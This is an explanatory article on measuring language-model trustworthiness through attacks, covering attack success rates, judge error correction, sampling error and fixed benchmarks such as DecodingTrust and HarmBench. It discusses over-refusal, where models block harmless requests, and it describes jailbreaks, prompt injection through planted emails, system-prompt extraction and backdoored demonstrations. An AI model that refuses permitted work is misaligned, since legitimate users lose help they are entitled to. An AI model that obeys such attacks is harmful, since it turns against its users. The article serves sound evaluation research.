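# Trustworthiness assessment of large language models through security tasks

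## How a security-based trust evaluation is built

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to reply to the text it receives. Companies use such models to answer customers, write software and handle email, and they want to know beforehand how far they can trust one. Testers commonly assess this by attacking the model, a practice called red teaming. They send it requests it should refuse, or hide instructions in the documents it reads, and count how often the attack works. The usual result is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge decides the attacker achieved under a stated procedure.

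*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the attack success rate (ASR) as a standard metric throughout the literature. Red teaming began mostly as a way to find a system's weaknesses and the attacks that exposed them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers and developers now also use ASRs to claim that one system is safer than another or that a safeguard has helped. Such claims depend on the many choices made in building the test.

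### What trustworthiness means

In this literature, a trustworthy model is one that people can rely on to behave acceptably. Resistance to attack is one part of trustworthiness, but researchers have not agreed on a list of the others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). According to NIST, a trustworthy system does its job correctly and consistently, does not endanger people or property, and is "secure and resilient", meaning it can withstand attacks and recover from them. It also protects privacy, keeps harmful bias in check, works in a way that people can explain and interpret, and is open enough that someone can be held accountable for what it does. TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), has eight dimensions, which *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era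 of Large Models* (2026) lists as truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. The European Union's expert group on AI also asks for human oversight.

TrustLLM's list has no heading for security, so attack results are reported under other names, which vary between papers. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) uses HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks, to measure "adversarial robustness". In *TrustLDM*, Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask a group of models much the same kind of harmful question and call the result "safety". A robustness score from one benchmark and a safety score from another may therefore come from the same sort of test.

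NIST warns that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but an average score hides the weakest one. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) presents TrustGen, a benchmark that scores language models on seven dimensions and then averages the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, averaged 78.56, but it scored 94.38 for safety and 55.70 for what the benchmark calls advanced AI risk.

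Trust evaluations include attacks on the model partly because security is a separate item on NIST's list, and NIST states on its *AI Research* page that the trustworthiness of AI depends "in part" on how secure it is. A system that an outsider can turn against its owner or user is hard to rely on, however accurate it is the rest of the time. Benign test questions also miss this kind of failure. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks but gave way more easily to hostile prompts.

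Another reason, a technical one, is that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, as NIST (2025) notes in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The owner's rules, the user's question and the text of a web page all arrive as text, and the model has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Anyone who can add text to the model's input may therefore be able to steer it.

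### Willingness, robustness and skill

Security tests tend to conflate three things that need separate tests: a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests, its resistance to a deliberate attacker, and its skill at offensive cyber work.

To measure willingness, a tester sends the harmful request as it stands and sees whether the model answers. To measure resistance, which the literature calls robustness, the tester has someone try to get around the refusal. A model can look very safe when tested only for willingness and still have little resistance to attack. Mo and colleagues tested four language diffusion models, which repeatedly refine a whole passage instead of writing from left to right as most language models do. With no attack, at most 3% of the answers were harmful. Under the strongest fixed attacks in the study, 58% to 93% were harmful, depending on the model and the set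 of questions.

Offensive cyber skill is the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. It is tested by giving the model break-in exercises and counting how many it completes. A high score is a reason to worry about what malicious users could do with the model, but it doesn't show whether the model would help them, and it is not a sign of trustworthiness. NIST's map of how developers build and release a model has separate boxes for evaluations of capabilities and evaluations of safeguards.

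Lack of skill can look like good behaviour. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, compare GPT-5 with GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. GPT-5 may come out worse on safety because it could help design a weapon, which GPT-2 cannot do. Mo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in some settings, where their harmful rate fell because the models had begun to produce repetitive or meaningless text. A test that asks for working attack code and counts everything else as a pass gives a refusal and a failed attempt the same mark.

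### The six steps

Suppose a bank plans to offer its customers a chat assistant and asks a tester whether people could misuse it.

The tester begins with a threat model, a statement of who attacks, with what access, resources and goals, and what counts as success. NIST distinguishes attackers by what they control. They may be able to send queries, alter documents the model will read, tamper with its training data, or change the model itself. Attackers also differ in knowledge, since a white-box attacker can see the model's internals and a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues write the threat model as a triple (s, D, C), where s is the rule for what counts as success, D the range of relevant harmful requests, and C the conditions under which the attacker works. In the bank's case, the attacker is an ordinary customer with a chat window, no inside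 knowledge and one try at each request, who wants material that the bank's policy forbids. Because this attacker is a casual outsider, assessing the threat from a patient criminal would require a different test.

The tester next writes 50 base requests, ten in each of five forbidden categories. A base request is a harmful request with no attack technique applied yet. These requests determine which harms the test can find. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks their designers had defined in advance, so a model can do well on nearly all of them and still fail in a way nobody had listed. If the attack is a planted instruction, the tester needs hijacking goals instead of base requests, each paired with an innocent task. For example, the user might ask for a summary of the inbox, while a hostile email in it contains an instruction to forward a contract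 to a stranger. AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking work, pairs its tasks and goals in this way.

The attack technique turns each base request into the text that the model actually receives. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as a transformation that takes a prompt P and returns a new prompt P′. (A test of willingness is then the special case in which P′ is the same as P.) For a sense of the range, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of work on jailbreaks, sort the techniques into seven families:

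- searches that use the model's probability scores or internals as a guide
- small edits to the surface of the text
- prompts that another language model writes and refines
- conversations that build up over several turns
- weaknesses peculiar to one model, for instance in how it handles certain languages
- strategies of persuasion that people have designed
- variations on ready-made templates

An attacker may develop the technique against the target itself, or against another model in the hope that it will also work on the target. The bank's tester applies one published template, unchanged, to all 50 requests. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but the bank learns nothing about how the target would respond to an attacker who reads each refusal and tries something else.

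The tester then has to decide what to test. The tested system is the model together with its settings, its filters and its system prompt, the standing instructions that the application's designer puts before every conversation. Even small settings can matter. When Mo and colleagues changed only the permitted length of the answer, without any attack, the rate of harmful answers rose from about 1% for short answers to about 14% at 1,024 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The bank's tester examines the assistant as customers will use it, with the bank's system prompt and a filter on the output. The result applies to that product, not to the underlying model, which another firm may use without a filter.

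A judge now reads each response and decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain keywords, a classifier (a small program that has learned to sort text into categories) or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge from the success rule s in the threat model. The rule is what the bank's policy experts would decide if they read everything carefully. The judge is a practical substitute for them, and it makes mistakes. The tester also has to choose what the judge sees. Xu and colleagues show it the original request instead of the attack version, because the disguise may have changed the wording so much that the intent is no longer clear. However, their formula for the ASR uses the attack version. The bank's tester uses a language model with written instructions to count an answer as a success only if a customer could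 use it. It marks ten of the 50 responses as successes.

What remains is aggregation, the step that turns separate verdicts into one rate. With S = 1 for a success and S = 0 for a failure,

ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₅₀) / 50 = 10 / 50 = 20%.

This is a one-shot rate, since each request got one response. The tester could instead have collected five responses to each request and counted the request as a success if any of them succeeded. That would have given an any-of-K rate with K = 5, which can only be equal or higher on the same assistant. Papers report both as the attack success rate.

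A pass-or-fail proportion also gives every request the same weight, whether it concerns an insult or a bomb. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or wholly on such proportions. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. These proportions also ignore how often each kind of request occurs. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm, which make up 0.05% of traffic, so unrefused self-harm requests come to about 1 in 100,000 queries. For sexual content, the same calculation (15.2% of 5.93%) gives about 9 in 1,000. Their table prints 1.2 in 1,000 for that category, which does not follow from their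 formula. Either figure is far higher than the one for self-harm, yet a test with ten requests in each category would give the two equal weight.

The bank has learned that, according to one automated judge, one configuration of the assistant gave usable answers to ten of 50 chosen requests when they were sent in one fixed disguise. The tester should also send the 50 requests undisguised. If the assistant answers two of them, and both are among the ten, the disguise accounts for only the other eight successes.

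### The main attack tasks

The bank's example is a test of jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, and the attack succeeds when the response supplies the forbidden material. Testers are particularly interested in universal jailbreaks, which are single reusable techniques that work on most harmful requests in some domain, though the threshold for "most" varies between studies.

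In NIST's taxonomy, jailbreaks and direct prompt injection are both direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's own user. In direct prompt injection, the user's text conflicts with instructions that carry more authority, such as the designer's system prompt, and the attack succeeds if the model follows the user instead. The output doesn't need to be dangerous, so a judge looking for harmful content can miss a successful attack. For example, it would pass a shop's assistant that grants an unauthorized discount, even though the assistant has failed the test.

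In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The user is innocent and often the victim. The attack succeeds only if the model carries out the instruction, for example by sending a file, recommending a fraudulent product or leaving a source out of a summary. Mentioning that the instruction exists is harmless, and arguably what a good assistant should do. "Prompt injection" on its own commonly refers to this indirect kind.

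Some attackers want information that the system holds. In system-prompt extraction, they try to recover the designer's hidden instructions, which firms may regard as trade secrets. Success is fairly easy to judge because the tester can compare the output with the real prompt. NIST cites work in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

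Tests for extraction of private or training data need more care, because a judge must have the true record to tell a leaked detail from one the model made up. Wang and colleagues tried to recover email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a collapsed energy company's correspondence that they used as a sample of training data. They also tried to recover personal details that someone had given the model earlier in the same conversation. An attack succeeds only if the model gives the correct detail, since models sometimes attach information to the wrong person, as NIST notes.

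Two further tasks involve no forbidden content. In adversarial rewording, the tester takes an ordinary language exercise, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and changes the wording in ways that should not affect the right answer. The attack succeeds when the model's answer goes from right to wrong. AdvGLUE is the standard collection of such items, and Wang and colleagues used it for the adversarial-robustness part of their benchmark. Misleading demonstrations exploit models' ability to learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. The tester corrupts the examples, perhaps by adding a false pattern or a backdoor, which is a trigger word that always appears with a particular answer. The attack succeeds when the model answers a new item wrongly. Both tasks test whether someone can make the model unreliable, which has very little to do with whether it would help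 a criminal.

Finally, some tests have a user openly ask an agent to do harm. An agent is a model that works through a job in steps, using tools such as a browser or a payment system and taking the result of each step into account in the next. If the user is honest but the agent follows a planted instruction, that is indirect prompt injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking. Testers should judge success by what the agent did, since an agent can agree to a fraud and then fail to fill in the form. A low success rate may mean that the agent refused or that it tried and failed, so testers need to record refusal and completion separately.

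An attack success rate (ASR) of 20% means different things in different tasks. It may count answers to forbidden questions in one task and wrong answers to harmless questions in another. A benchmark that averages these rates is combining measurements of different things.

### Why over-refusal belongs in the test

The bank could reduce its ASR to zero by having the assistant refuse every question, but the assistant would then also refuse harmless requests. This problem is called over-refusal, and an ASR doesn't measure it.

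Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful prompts. Such a measure rewards refusal wherever it occurs. Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 of them evaluate attacks by attack success rate (ASR) alone. They warn that a trivial defence that always gives safe-looking but useless answers can score as robust. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* reports that some existing models were so cautious with harmless questions that they became less helpful.

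To measure over-refusal, a tester sends harmless requests and counts how many the system refuses. These requests should resemble harmful ones, because even a model that blocks too much will answer unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. At the bank, customers may ask how card fraud works so that they can avoid it. Refusing to answer them would be what *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* calls a false positive, an unnecessary block. A successful attack is a false negative, a threat that gets through.

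Xu and colleagues suggest a related check, which they call utility preservation, that compares the system's scores on ordinary tasks with and without the defence. This will catch a defence that makes the model worse in general, but it can easily miss over-refusal, since ordinary tasks seldom look suspicious enough to set off a filter.

Suppose the tester adds 50 harmless questions about fraud and passwords, and the assistant refuses five of them, or 10%. The bank then tightens the filter, and the ASR falls from 20% to 4%. Xu and colleagues measure a defence's success by dividing the fall in the ASR by the original ASR, which gives the new filter a score of 0.8 out of 1. But the assistant now refuses 20 of the 50 harmless questions, or 40%. Whether the bank should keep the new filter depends on two things the tester has not measured: what a successful attack would cost the bank and how many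 of its customers ask such questions.

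## What an attack success rate estimates

The bank's tester reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 20% because an automated judge marked ten of 50 responses as successes. That figure summarizes the judge's marks on those 50 responses, but the bank wants to know what will happen when customers send other requests of the same kind, and perhaps whether a rival assistant that scored 30% would be a worse choice. For either purpose, it has to treat the 20% as an estimate of something it cannot observe directly. Chouldechova and colleagues use statistics and social science measurement theory to define what an ASR estimates and to determine when two ASRs can be meaningfully compared.

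### The quantity behind the rate

Statisticians distinguish an estimate, the number a study produces, from an estimand, the true quantity the researchers want to know. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a clinical trial in which 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three years, against 65% of those on a new one. The difference in survival is a fact about the patients in the trial. A doctor who prescribes the new treatment to other people infers that survival would also be higher in the wider population. Anyone who calls the new treatment "superior" also assumes that three-year survival is the right thing to compare, whatever the side effects or the cost. Similarly, a team that reports an ASR of 65% for its new jailbreak and 40% for an older one has measured one set of attacks. To claim that its method is better, the team must infer that the result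 holds beyond those attacks and judge what "better" means.

In an attack test, the estimand depends on the threat model's success rule s, range of requests D and attack conditions C, together with a rule for combining repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues call it the attack success probability, α. In the simplest case, with one response to each request,

α = Pr[s(L(P′), P) = 1], with P drawn at random from D,

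where L(P′) is the system's response to P′, the attack version of the base request P. In other words, α is the chance that a randomly chosen request from D, sent in its attack version, gets a response that really breaks the rule. The ASR is what the tester gets by substituting a written list of requests for D and a fallible judge for s.

A precise definition of undesirable behaviour can still be a poor one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines it as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A simple text search would judge this perfectly, so the ASR would be very accurate but have nothing to do with safety. They distinguish measurement error, the distance between the ASR and α, from conceptual gaps, which arise when α itself is a poor definition of what people mean by safety. Collecting more data reduces only some kinds of measurement error and does not reduce a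 conceptual gap.

### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the estimands, the quantities the ASRs estimate, would support the claim being made. A trial that compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. Similar mistakes are common in attack research. In one published comparison, one attack scored 89% with 392 responses per request in which to succeed, and its rival scored 31% with one response per request.

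Rates with the same name can also differ in other ways. Teams may tune an attack on the same requests they report or test it on fresh ones, and they may apply one fixed technique to every request or build a new attack for each. The denominator can be the number of attempts or the number of goals, meaning distinct requests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides confirmed jailbreaks by attempts, so a request sent in several disguises counts several times. If a tester sends 100 requests in ten disguises each, and 50 of the requests succeed in exactly one disguise while the rest fail, the rate is 5% by attempts (50 of 1,000) and 50% by goals (50 of 100). The study's figure of 3.00% for persuasion attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 is a rate by attempts, so it is not comparable to a rate by goals.

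Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar weakness. If a system has an ASR of 40% for adult content and 10% for hate speech, it may be more vulnerable in the first area, or the benchmark's requests for adult content may be easier. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the two rates would make sense if both sets of requests came from real traffic, because the rates would then measure how often the system misbehaves in each area under ordinary use.

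The second condition is measurement validity, which requires each ASR to measure its own α accurately. This condition can fail because of the requests, since some benchmarks include "harmful" requests that a system can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. It can also fail because of the judge.

### How judge error changes the rate

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and two rates describe how well it avoids them. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If a fraction α of attacks really succeed, the judge correctly counts TPR × α of the total. The remaining 1 − α are failures, and the judge adds FPR × (1 − α) of the total by mistake. On average, then,

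expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to two systems, A and B, that are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5 for both. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected ASR is 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. A TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for A, and 0.90 and 0.30 for B, would produce these figures. Out of 1,000 responses from A, 500 are real successes. The judge correctly labels 380 of these as successes, but also labels 80 of the 500 failures as successes. For B, the corresponding numbers are 450 and 150. The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system, but most of its mistakes on A are missed successes, which lower the ASR, while most on B are failures labeled as successes, which raise it. Checking the judge's overall accuracy on each system would not reveal this problem.

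Judges behave differently on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier jailbreak study in which both judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful output, a mistake that was rare on other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a lower ASR than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% against 40%), while a judge built on ChatGPT reversed the order (64% against 36%). Error rates can also differ between attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that the attack that succeeds more often can then receive the lower score. Researchers rarely check the judge, according to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026).

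The direction of the error depends on how often attacks really succeed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies the same formula for language-model judges in general. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, the judged rate is too high when the true rate is below 0.75 and too low when it is above. Most developers hope for true rates far below 0.75, where false positives cause most of the error. For a well-defended system with a true rate of 1% and a fairly good judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected ASR is about 5.9%, and roughly 85% of the counted successes are false. A second system that is twice as vulnerable, at 2%, would score 6.7%, so the same judge has more trouble telling systems apart as they get better.

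### Correcting for the judge

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned around:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

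The tester has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses labeled by people. Suppose the bank collects 50 responses that experts agree are successes and 50 that they agree are failures, and the judge classifies 45 of each correctly. Its TPR is then 0.9 and its FPR 0.1, and the corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 12.5%. The correction removes the known bias, but the range of uncertainty is still very wide. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the test and the calibration set, and for the bank it runs from 0% to about 30%.

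The correction can also produce a negative rate, which is impossible, when the ASR is lower than the estimated FPR. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem in measuring how often recommendation systems suggest items outside a catalogue. For one catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled examples of such items to estimate one of the judge's error rates, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

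Calibrating the judge once and applying the result to every model can also distort comparisons. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions with known answers, where the judge decided whether a model's answer was correct. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. The judge could hardly distinguish right from wrong answers by Gemma (TPR − FPR was about 0.09) but did better on Qwen (about 0.38). Because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, a small value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

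Calibrating separately for each model avoided the confident mistake, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points. Another estimator, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size. These were tests of knowledge, so the figures may not apply to attacks. The same arithmetic does apply, and the Claude 2.1 example suggests that error rates also vary between models in attack tests.

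*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision (the share of its counted successes that people confirm). If experts confirmed six of the bank's ten successes, the rate would fall from 20% to 12%. This removes false positives but does not add any successes the judge missed among the other 40 responses, so the result may be too low. Someone has to read responses the judge marked as safe to find the missed successes.

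### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, another 50 requests would probably not produce exactly ten successes. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the test many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. For ten successes in 50, the interval runs from about 11% to 33%. The bank therefore has little reason to prefer its assistant to a rival that scored 30% on a test of the same size.

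A score of zero leaves uncertainty too. If the true rate is α, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − α)⁵⁰. At α = 7.1%, this is about 2.5%, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval. A tester who sees no successes in 50 requests can therefore rule out only rates above roughly 7%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 368 requests with no successes.

Larger tests help, but they don't separate every pair of models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models with 250 prompts each and found significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs. It did not correct for making 21 comparisons. At its 5% threshold, about one pair would appear to differ by chance even if all seven models were equally vulnerable.

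These intervals are calculated as if the requests were drawn at random from D, but usually somebody wrote or picked them. The intervals also leave out judge error, which is harder to notice in a larger test. With 5,000 responses, a tester could be very confident that system B's rate is close to 0.60 when the true value is 0.50.

A test can also miss rare failures, because a deployed system receives far more requests than any test contains. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 queries has about a 0.5% chance of appearing in a test of 50, but would occur about 100 times in a million queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small tests. They estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. They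 could predict whether such behaviours would appear at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method relies on the largest probabilities, so an average success rate does not provide enough information for it.

### Average and worst case

Suppose a tester tries 100 attack techniques on each of two systems, and the average ASR is 1% for both. On the first system, every technique works on 1% of requests. On the second, one technique works every time and the other 99 never work, so anyone who learns that one technique can get the second system to comply with any request. A tester who tried only ten of the 100 techniques on the second system, chosen at random, would have a 90% chance of missing that technique and reporting an ASR of zero.

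The first system may also be unsafe. If each technique works on a different 1% of requests, an attacker who tries all 100 techniques will succeed with every request. If they all work on the same 1%, the other 99% are safe from all of them. The average success rate is 1% in both cases, so the tester also needs to know which requests each technique works on.

Real results show similar gaps. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 variants of one family of encoding attacks on three open models, using the same 100 harmful requests throughout.

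| Model | Mean ASR over 36 variants | Best single variant | Requests broken by at least one variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |

Llama's three figures apply to different attackers. An attacker who picks a variant at random can expect to succeed 2.7% of the time, one who knows the best variant 17% of the time, and one with time to try all 36 can succeed on 43% of the requests. Maple and colleagues recommend publishing all three kinds of figure. Which one matters most depends on the threat model. The bank's casual customer is closer to the first attacker, unless a forum has published the best variant.

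All three figures cover only the variants somebody tried. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines worst-case robustness by whether any successful attack exists within a specified range of changes to the input. Testing with strong attacks can only put an upper bound on that robustness. If the best known attack succeeds on 43% of requests, the system resists at most 57% in the worst case, and a better attack could lower that figure.

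### When one success is enough

Many red teamers would reply that they want to find out whether a weakness exists so that developers can fix it, not to estimate a rate, and that one good example is enough for this. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. They say their argument is mainly about ASRs that people might compare, and that red teaming can also produce useful examples of failures nobody had anticipated.

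If a developer claims that no customer can get the assistant to reveal another person's account details, a single confirmed case disproves the claim, regardless of how the tester chose the request or how many attempts came before. The tester still has to define success clearly and confirm that the details are real, because a convincing but invented account number would not disprove the claim.

Failing to find a successful attack does not prove that none exists, as the 7% limit after 50 failures illustrates. Finding one successful attack on each of two systems does not show which is safer, since one attack may be a trick that anyone could use and the other may have taken weeks of expert work. A red team that calls a new version safer because it found fewer problems is making an estimate, not an existence proof, and needs to know how hard it looked each time.

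### Following one system over time

Developers have a different defence of the ASR, which is that they can run the same requests, techniques, settings and judge on every new version. The absolute number may be wrong, but a change in it should still show whether the system is improving. An earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), argued that ASRs generally should not be compared "across time, settings, or systems". The later paper sets out conditions under which such comparisons can work, which leaves more room for this defence.

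The judge-error formula partly supports the developers. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the expected change in the ASR is (TPR − FPR) times the change in the true rate, α. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the expected ASR falls from 26% to 18% when the true rate falls from 20% to 10%. Both ASR figures are too high, and they show a fall of 8 percentage points instead of 10, but the direction is right.

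The judge's error rates can change even when the protocol is fixed, however, because they also depend on how the system writes. Suppose the new version phrases its refusals in a way that leads the judge to misclassify more of them as successful attacks, and the FPR rises to 0.2. The ASR then goes from 26% to 27%, although the true rate has halved.

The requests can also lose their value. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a development team that includes a benchmark in the training data for its next version. The procedure stays the same, but the results no longer show how the system handles requests it has not seen. They also argue that the procedure does not have to be identical. Someone measuring toxic speech in Canada needs one definition but different tests in English and French. By the same reasoning, a developer can replace old requests with new ones, as long as both sets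 represent the same range of harms and are about equally difficult.

A developer can make a fixed test more informative by having people label a sample of responses from each version of the system, and by adding new requests each time the test is run. If the attack success rate falls on the old requests but not on comparable new ones, the developer has probably tuned the system to the old requests.

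## Fixed sets of attack prompts

Developers who want to run the same test on every new version, or on a rival's system, usually start from a fixed set of prompts that someone has already written or collected. Some sets contain attacks that are ready to send. Others contain only base requests, and the tester chooses the attack technique, so two teams using the same set can run quite different tests.

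### Attacks inside a trust score

*DecodingTrust* (2023) included attacks in a general assessment of trustworthiness. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of research on trustworthy language processing, describes it as one of the first broad evaluations of proprietary models. Wang and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotype bias, adversarial robustness, robustness to unfamiliar styles and topics, robustness to misleading demonstrations, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. Attacks appear under most of these headings. In the stereotype test, for example, some instructions told the model to be biased against a chosen group. The ethics test used jailbreaking prompts to try to make the model label an immoral act as acceptable, rather than help someone carry it out.

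For the suite's toxicity test, for example, Wang and colleagues took 1,200 unfinished texts that tend to draw abusive language and 1,200 harmless ones from a public collection. Each model continued each text 25 times, and an automated classifier scored every continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-4 produced at least one toxic continuation for 31% of the first group and 0.3% of the second, compared with 32% and 1.2% for GPT-3.5. When the researchers added instructions to disregard the content policy and be offensive, both models produced toxic continuations for 98% to 100% of the texts, including the harmless ones.

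These rates count a prompt if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, so they easily reach or approach 100%, and 98% against 100% hardly separates the two models. The average score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations shows the difference more clearly. For harmless openings under attack, GPT-4 averaged 0.91 and GPT-3.5 averaged 0.76, although GPT-4 was slightly less toxic without the attack (0.11 against 0.13). These scores are the toxicity evidence for the finding that GPT-4 was better on standard tests but easier to mislead.

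Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. This explanation fits their findings that GPT-4 was also more vulnerable to backdoored demonstrations and to instructions that asked for biased answers. But GPT-4 protected personal details better overall and was less easily misled by false patterns in worked examples. The comparison can't establish the cause, because the two models differ in many ways. The attack instructions were partly in the system prompt, which an ordinary customer cannot edit, so the toxicity figures describe what a developer, or an intruder who had reached the system prompt, could do.

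For a group of open models, Wang and colleagues turned the results into one score for each perspective. The toxicity score gives equal weight to ordinary and adversarial instructions:

toxicity score = 1 − (T₁ + T₂) / 2,

where T₁ is the average worst-of-25 toxicity under ordinary instructions and T₂ the same average under attack. A model that is perfectly polite until someone attacks it (T₁ = 0, T₂ = 1) scores 0.5. A model that is moderately abusive to everybody (T₁ = T₂ = 0.5) also scores 0.5. A firm whose staff are the only users might happily accept the first model and would probably reject the second.

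TrustLLM followed in 2024. Its framework names eight dimensions of trustworthiness, but the benchmark tests only six, omitting transparency and accountability, according to *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review of work on ethical and robust language models. The benchmark tests 16 models on more than 30 datasets and groups jailbreaks with plain requests for misuse under safety.

Later work has averaged these dimensions into one score. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) tested a small model, Gemma 1.1 7B, and several compressed copies of it for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, and used the plain mean of the four as the overall score. One compressed copy scored 61.41 overall and another 60.45. The first was worse on ethics (74.87 against 81.12) and privacy (52.70 against 58.40) and about level on robustness, but it scored 16 points higher on fairness. Someone using the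 overall score to choose between them for handling medical records would have picked the copy that was worse on privacy.

### HarmBench and the verdict on DeepSeek

*HarmBench* (2024) sets out three aims for red-teaming evaluations: breadth, comparability and robust metrics. Its core is a list of 400 harmful behaviours that an attacker might want from a model. These are base requests, to which the tester adds the attack. Its first results covered 18 attack methods and 33 models.

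*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) counts 398 of HarmBench's 400 text items by type: 199 standard items, which are direct harmful requests; 99 contextual items, which place the request in a longer scenario; and 100 items that ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. The items that are not about copyright cover cybercrime (67), misinformation (65), illegal activities (63), chemical or biological harm (56), harassment (25) and general harm (22). These counts leave out HarmBench's multimodal category. HarmBench also includes a classifier for judging the answers, which agrees with human judgements about as well as GPT-4 does, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*.

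Copyright makes up a quarter of the total, so a model that refuses every dangerous request but recites any song lyric on demand would have an ASR of about 25%. By this measure, it would do worse than a model that keeps to copyright law but helps with every chemical and biological item, which would have an ASR of 14%.

In January 2025, the networking company Cisco published a test of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that a Chinese start-up had just released. Its researchers drew 50 of HarmBench's 400 behaviours at random and ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm against each. They detected refusals automatically and had people check the jailbreaks. Cisco reported that the algorithm succeeded on all 50, an ASR of 100%. The assessment cost less than $50.

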